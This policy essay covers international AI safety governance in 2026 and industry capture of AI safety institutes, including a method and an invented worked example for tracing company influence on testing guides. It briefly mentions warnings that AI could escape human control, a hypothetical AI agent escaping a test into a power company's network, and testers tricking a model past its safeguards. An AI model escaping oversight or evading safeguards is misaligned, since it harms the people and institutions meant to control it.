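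Altman told the Council that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). This is hard to reconcile with the proposal of two days earlier. If no level of such risk is acceptable, somebody has to check a dangerous model before release and be able to block its release. OpenAI's international standards would help whoever does the checking, but only a national government could give them any power.

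Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that the briefing came amid warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and escape human control. It made sense for the Council to hear from executives, who know a great deal about this. But they were discussing risks created by their own products, and their preferred solutions would affect their competitors. It would be better if an institute or the UN's Scientific Panel commented on the executives' technical claims at the same meeting.

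The US government disagreed with much of the agenda. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) contrasts the executives' appeal with President Trump's rejection of a global approach. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Council that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". OpenAI had asked the US government to lead. Its plan fits the American position much better than the joint statement does, because the plan creates no new international authority and imposes no duties that a government has not chosen. OpenAI may have designed the plan to fit that position, or it may believe voluntary standards are the most that states would accept.

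### What followed

The White House's joint commitment in late September left companies to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). France then tried to bring governments and developers together in one text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which came out on 9 November after a meeting organised by Macron. Its signatories said that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, and they credited policymakers, researchers and AI companies with laying the groundwork for cooperation. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Canada joined other countries and the developers Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI in signing. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*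 (2026) presents the text as a diplomatic statement.

At Seoul, companies and governments made their promises in separate documents, so readers could tell them apart. When both sign the same text, a company can refuse to sign because of a sentence it dislikes, which gives governments that want its signature a reason to soften that sentence. There is no public evidence that this happened in Paris, but the outcome makes it reasonable to ask. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft also signed, that the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. The French presidency could settle the question by publishing the draft it sent to the companies.

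The next opportunity is probably the G20. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's presidency. After the Paris meeting, the UK government still planned to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The UK also coordinates the Network, so it could bring the institutes' methods and a political text together. Because China, India and the United States all belong to the G20, an agreement there would be more useful than one in the Network, but harder to reach.

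Around the end of November, OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made a more demanding proposal for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass the check. OpenAI also said it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

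This goes further than the plan of 21 September, because a common threshold is nearly a condition for continuing. It also gives the institutes a clearer job. Before anyone bases a rule on a proposed measure of monitoring, they could test whether the measure tracks the real ability to catch a misbehaving model. No government seems to have taken up either proposal in full by early December.

### The governments the institutes do not reach

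China has never belonged to the Network, so nobody represents the Chinese government or Chinese developers when CAISI or the British institute brings a company's evidence to a Network meeting. OpenAI's plan does not include a Chinese institute either. China has a rough counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together Chinese research bodies and began work in February 2025.

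The Network's members have reasons to leave China out. Details of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker, and the United States already uses export controls to keep some advanced AI technology from China. Companies would share less with institutes if they expected Chinese officials to read it. The Network's published work contains few secrets, however, and Chinese testers can read the guide. But they had no chance to object before the ten members agreed on it, so China has little reason to treat it as an international norm.

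China takes part through other routes. It nominated an expert for the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. Chinese and American experts also work together in the standards committee SC 42. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the political gap between the two countries is growing, which would make these contacts more important.

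The most important link in September 2026 was directly between the US and Chinese governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a way to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, mentions a possible hotline, and de Mooij describes the outcome as a narrow deal on incidents.

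According to Axios' *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* (2026), industry recommendations will heavily inform the American approach to this coordination. OpenAI's severity levels could therefore reach Beijing through the US Treasury before the Network has discussed them. The details of these levels would affect which incidents the two governments tell each other about. If an AI agent escaped from a test and entered a power company's network without doing damage, and Washington counted this as a national security incident but Beijing did not, only Washington would alert the other. An American developer that helps set the levels would influence these exchanges, and the British, Japanese and Kenyan institutes would have no chance to question its reasoning.

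### The case for UN channels

The main argument for the UN is that almost all governments are already members. Frontier models affect people in nearly every country, but only ten members agree on the Network's texts. In the General Assembly's debate in September, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five speakers four years earlier. A government without an institute or a frontier developer has no say in the Network, but it can question a company's claims in the Dialogue.

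To make the UN more useful, Finlay and Bogantes Zamora suggest creating a formal channel from the Scientific Panel to the Dialogue before the Dialogue meets again in May 2027, because scientists and diplomats now work separately. They also want a common safety baseline built from existing texts, including the OECD's AI principles, the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments, and ISO and NIST standards. They propose a trust fund, like the one that supports the IPCC, to pay for poorer governments, researchers and civil society groups to attend. Finally, they suggest that a few countries could run joint regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where companies test products under several countries' rules at once.

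Much of this is sensible, and the trust fund would do the most to balance industry's influence, because large developers can always afford to send people to Geneva. But the common baseline would draw on several texts that companies helped shape, including the Seoul commitments, which are the companies' own promises. Once the UN combines these texts, readers may mistake something companies were willing to sign for the view of member states. The UN should therefore state the source of each provision.

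The strongest practical objection is American opposition. The General Assembly appointed the Panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Many of the leading developers are American, and a UN body cannot make them provide access to their models. Kratsios's warning to the Council shows that the US government is unlikely to compel them on the UN's behalf. The Panel can still be useful without that access, because it can assess whatever developers and institutes publish.

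Confidentiality is also a problem, because a company that hesitates to describe a weakness to ten governments will not describe it to 193, some of which might exploit it. So many states take time to agree, and they can end up with vague wording. The UN Panel responded quickly to the Hugging Face incident, but describing an incident is much easier than agreeing on a rule to prevent another.

Some critics also fear that governments hostile to free expression would use a global body to justify controls on what AI systems may output. The joint statement partly addresses this concern by focusing on testing, incidents and dangerous capabilities. A body limited to those tasks would have less room for censorship than one overseeing AI in general.

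For now, sensitive testing is better left to the institutes, with the UN assessing what they publish. The Panel could ask the institutes for test results in a common format, with the developers' objections attached, and present both to the Dialogue. China could then question the methods without getting access to an unreleased American model, and a developer would have to defend its evidence to governments it had not chosen. This would require the institutes to publish more than they do today, but CAISI has recently been publishing less.

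## Checking whose views shaped the result

An institute, the Network and a standards committee may all rework an idea about testing before it reaches a summit or the UN. An outsider who has only the final text cannot tell which parts came from companies. Some parts should come from them, because companies know things about their models that governments don't. The danger is capture, in which an industry sways a public body's decisions in its own favour over a long period.

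### What counts as capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. This excludes bad rules that no company asked for and good rules that a company persuaded a government to adopt.

The draft and final version of a guide can look the same whether industry input improved the guide, made it worse or had no effect. Suppose an institute's draft tells testers to run every question five times, a developer asks for two, and the final version says two. The developer may have sent test records showing that results hardly change after the second run, and staff may have confirmed this on other models. In that case the institute made good use of a company's expertise. Staff may also have reached the same conclusion from their own tests before the developer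 wrote to them. But if staff knew that results keep changing after the second run and cut the number to please the developer, industry influence made the guide worse.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself prove capture. Even proof that a company had weakened a guide would cover only one decision, and showing a lasting shift would require finding the same pattern in several texts.

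The public interest is also hard to define. Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve and got 14 different goals, including innovation, legal certainty and preventing harm. Someone who cares most about innovation may welcome a shorter test that someone else considers reckless. Anyone judging a text should write down what it was supposed to achieve before looking at who asked for what.

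Capture can make rules too strict as well as too weak. In the classic theory, which goes back to the economist George Stigler, established firms support tough rules that keep newcomers out. The head of Cohere suspected something similar when three larger developers planned their own standards authority. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as making capture more likely: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the industry, and resources concentrated in a few firms.

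### What experts told Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with Americans from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI and whether any were missing. The right-hand column below applies the answers to institutes, which the study did not cover.

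| Mechanism | Interviews, out of 17 | How it could affect an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies help choose which questions the institute studies |
| Advocacy | 13 | A company's policy team asks for a private meeting about a draft |
| Academic capture | 10 | Staff rely on research that a company funded or supplied with computing power |
| Information management | 9 | A company shares a good score and keeps the transcripts |
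| Status | 7 | Staff trust a famous engineer's opinion more than a test |
| Media capture | 7 | Friendly press coverage makes a company's claim look settled |

Most of the experts feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors.

Agenda-setting includes deciding what to measure, which is a large part of an institute's job. One researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, which draws attention away from jobs and inequality. Institutes work almost entirely on technical questions, and a former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they have better statistics than their opponents.

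The numbers count the interviews that treated a mechanism as important, but they don't measure how often it works or how much effect it has. Two more interviews mentioned agenda-setting than advocacy, but agenda-setting is not necessarily more powerful. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They also looked only for harmful influence. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured.

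The study covers the United States, and Wei and colleagues warn that capture may look very different in international institutions. The study is also nearly three years old. None of the experts thought companies were trying to change who does the regulating, but by September 2026 three of the largest developers were planning their own standards body.

### Later attempts to measure influence

Researchers have since worked with much larger samples, though none of them measures companies' influence on an international AI text directly.

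Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. Of the articles, 75 came from Reuters and were published around the time of the EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The most common mechanisms were trying to shape public debate, and breaking or stretching laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. Breaking copyright law, however, is weak evidence that a company influenced a testing guide.

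The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles. The other 25 came from a collection the researchers had put together because the articles concerned capture. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those and in 3% of the Reuters articles. Two people read each article. Before they discussed their differences, they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles and no mechanisms in common in 35. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs.

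Tran and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and counted the sources that each comment cited. Comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture agencies through public comments alone.

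That finding is more reassuring about public comments than about institutes, because a company's most valuable evidence is rarely a citation. A developer is more likely to show an institute the records of an unreleased model during a private test than to attach them to a public comment. Companies can also leave formal arguments to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

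An agency may mention a comment without changing its rule in response. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules. In that study, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this partly to make their rules easier to defend in court.

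Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, come closer to measuring results. They gathered 42.3 million comments on American rules of all kinds from 44 agencies, and used language models to match claims in the comments with provisions in the draft and final rules. Agencies took wording from 10.8% of the matching comments when they modified a provision, and from 26% when they added a new one to the final rule. People who checked a sample of these borrowings by hand confirmed 80% of them.

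These percentages leave out provisions that stayed the same, which were more than six times as common as modified ones, so they don't measure a comment's chance of success. American agencies have to respond to significant comments on binding rules, but an institute that writes voluntary guidance usually has no such duty, so comments to it could succeed at quite different rates.

A policy can match what organisations asked for even if they did not influence it. IAPP's *AI in every home* reports that many of the 755 organisations that commented on the US AI Action Plan of July 2025 had asked for AI education and more energy for data centres, and the administration promised both. But the previous administration had also promoted AI training, so officials may not have needed persuading. Only a few of the organisations had prioritised the plan's campaign against "woke AI", while frequent requests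 for a privacy law and for limits on high-risk uses were not met.

The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) includes a statement from Anthropic that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. That may well be true, but it does not show that the submission caused any of the recommendations.

### Tracing requests from submission to final text

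An official or an outsider can trace influence on a single text by hand.

1. Collect all the submissions, including those from trade associations, and note which companies belong to each association.
2. Split them into separate requests that the institute could accept or refuse. "Make testing practical" is too vague, but "cut the number of runs from five to two" is specific enough.
3. Compare the drafts sentence by sentence and list the changes.
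4. Mark what happened to each request. Spangher and colleagues use four labels that work well here: the agency took up the wording directly, responded in its own words, covered only the same topic, or went the other way. Two people should do this separately and then discuss their differences.
5. For every adopted request, look for another explanation, such as an earlier publication by the institute, a new law, or the same request from somebody else.

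Recording each company's input separately, as well as in total, is useful because an industry average will hide cases where an institute accepts everything from one developer and nothing from another. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed the comments on the Action Plan and found clear differences within the industry. Older enterprise technology firms often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI, while the frontier labs and internet platforms mostly wanted to move faster. Anthropic stood out by stressing safety.

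In the following invented example, an institute publishes a draft guide, receives 60 requests and then publishes the final version.

| | Companies | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 | 20 |
| Adopted | 18 (45%) | 5 (25%) |
| Adopted requests that only endorsed wording already in the draft | 10 | 0 |
| Requests without those endorsements | 30 | 20 |
| Adopted without those endorsements | 8 (27%) | 5 (25%) |

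Companies did about as well as everyone else if we exclude comments that only supported what the draft already contained. Ten of the companies' 18 successes were comments of this kind, such as "we support the requirement to keep logs", and the institute changed nothing in response to them. With these comments included, the companies' success rate is nearly twice everyone else's, a gap of 20 percentage points. Without them, the gap is about two points, and one more adopted request would have raised the others' rate to 30%, above the companies' rate.

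A company's endorsement of wording should stay in the count if somebody else asked the institute to delete that wording, because the company's support may have saved it. Requests also differ in importance. If one of the eight remaining successes changed the threshold that determines which models the guide covers, a developer might value that change more than the other seven together.

NIST's zero draft on documentation would be a good text to try this check on, because the comments are public. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's support for public-facing documentation, for example, would count as an endorsement. For AI 800-2, an outsider would first have to obtain the comments from NIST.

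### Influence before the first draft

Leaving out the 10 endorsements is fair only if companies had no part in the original wording. If staff had picked up those 10 points from developers while testing their models, the correction would have removed the companies' greatest success, and the true figure would be closer to 45% than to 27%. This could easily happen, since CAISI based AI 800-2 partly on its work with American AI organisations that it did not name.

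A European think tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the stage before a first draft may be the most important, because it determines what a law looks like. By the time an institute asks for comments, it has already chosen the topic, the intended readers and the structure, and few people will comment on a missing chapter. For example, the Network's guide has no chapter on testing safeguards, and comparing drafts would not show why.

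Officials may also give companies what they want without being asked, for instance because they fear losing access to the next model. A count of companies' requests will miss this influence. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), an article in the Policy Studies Journal, points out that researchers know little about how often interest groups reach their goals without active lobbying.

Other records can help with these early stages. *Who shapes Web standards?* (2025) describes earlier research that measured companies' weight in the body that sets technical standards for the web by counting editors, working group members and mailing list messages. Large companies, especially American and European ones, ranked highest. For an institute's guide, an investigator would want to know who worked on the underlying tests, who wrote the first outline, and which companies staff met before they published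 anything. These records show who had the opportunity to influence the guide, but they don't prove that anyone did. Asking several drafters separately where a sentence came from may give stronger evidence.

### Too close or too distant

Critics worry that the institutes give company preferences the authority of government. Each body that adopts a developer's testing method adds its own authority to it, while the developer's name usually disappears early. A buyer in Nairobi sees only that ten governments recommend the method. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want rules that match what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money on complying. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* also reports concerns about undue industry influence on the institutes' agendas.

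An institute that keeps companies at a distance, on the other hand, may produce guidance that nobody can apply. Staff who have never worked with a developer might tell testers to record a model's full reasoning, even though the developer shows outsiders only a summary. A small testing firm would then have to ignore the advice or turn down the work. Institutes also need people who have built AI models. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the British institute had hired top researchers from large AI companies, and that public bodies have to compete with those companies for staff. Wei and colleagues are concerned about capture but still consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

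An institute should work more closely with companies when it is gathering evidence than when it is weighing preferences. It can work closely with a company's engineers on a test and still decide without them how much risk is acceptable or which developers a rule should cover. Staff may overlook a technical consequence if they decide without the engineers, but companies can point it out once the institute publishes a draft.

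### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing comments is the easiest safeguard. NIST publishes the comments on some texts but not others. Carvão and colleagues could do their study only because the White House had published the responses on the Action Plan. Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests for 146 comments that were not public.

Some bodies publish a summary of feedback instead. The working group behind *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) received more than 60 submissions on its draft, at least a quarter of them from industry. The group summarised the feedback and explained how it had used it, but named no contributors, in line with the privacy terms on its feedback form. Readers can therefore learn that feedback led to a change, but not who gave it. Companies are probably more candid under such terms, and may save their frank remarks for private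 meetings if an institute publishes names.

A public log of meetings would fill part of that gap. The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, registers its high-level members' meetings with lobbyists. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues cited a count in which 77% of the registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. No institute in the Network seems to publish a comparable log for the technical staff who test models. Such a log could reveal that a developer has a new model nearly ready, so an institute might have to publish the entries a few months late. Each entry would also have to give the specific subject of the meeting, because a description like "discussed evaluation" is too vague to be useful.

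Most of the experts doubted that transparency would be enough to curb industry influence. Birhane and colleagues want binding rules for contact between government and industry, based on experience with tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical companies. Strict rules would make it harder to lobby an institute in private, but they could also delay technical help, such as a phone call in which an engineer explains why a test keeps crashing.

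Institutes should also name their funders and any staff who have another employer. Digital Watch reports that in 2024 many members of Japan's institute, including some of its leaders, worked there part-time while keeping their jobs in industry. This gives the institute up-to-date knowledge that it would struggle to buy, but it also means that someone may help write a testing method while working for a company that has to pass the test. The institute could list contributors' employers on each text and keep people out of decisions about their own company, though some companies might then withdraw their staff.

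Funding is easier to disclose than divided loyalties. For example, OpenAI's and Microsoft's support for a British research programme is public. But an institute that discloses a donor's support still depends on that donor if it needs the money again next year.

Limits on moving between institutes and companies could have the biggest drawbacks. One expert predicted that industry would eagerly recruit whoever wrote the first AI rules, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay friendly with companies. But if the British institute barred its staff from joining a developer for two years after leaving, many of the researchers it needs would never apply. A narrower rule could bar new employees from working on their former employer's models for a year, but in an institute with a dozen staff, that might leave nobody qualified to test them. The institutes do not seem to have published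 such limits, though general civil service rules may cover some cases. Another expert said ethics offices often know too little about the AI industry to judge conflicts of interest properly.

Paying civil society groups and smaller countries to take part offsets some of the difference in resources. The digital industry spent €151 million lobbying the EU in 2025, according to a count by two campaign groups reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). That is about 110 times the EU's average yearly payment to a consumer group for its work on standards, though the two sums cover different activities. But public money can make a group reluctant to criticise the government that pays it, so an independent fund with several donors would be better. More participants also mean more comments to read and a slower process.

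Smaller countries need expertise as well as travel money. The post on the OECD site suggests lending them experts and sharing technical tools. A British expert on loan to Kenya's institute could help it question a developer's evidence, although the expert may also bring British priorities.

Institutes can check the evidence itself by replicating tests independently. In November 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Digital Watch, they found that people could trick it into giving answers its safeguards should have prevented. The Network's joint tests serve a similar purpose.

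Replication needs computing power, skilled staff and often the company's permission. It also shows more people how to get around a model's safeguards. An institute cannot repeat every test, so it should start with claims that would change the text and rest on one company's data. Before cutting the number of runs in the guide from five to two, staff would repeat the developer's test on models from at least two other companies.
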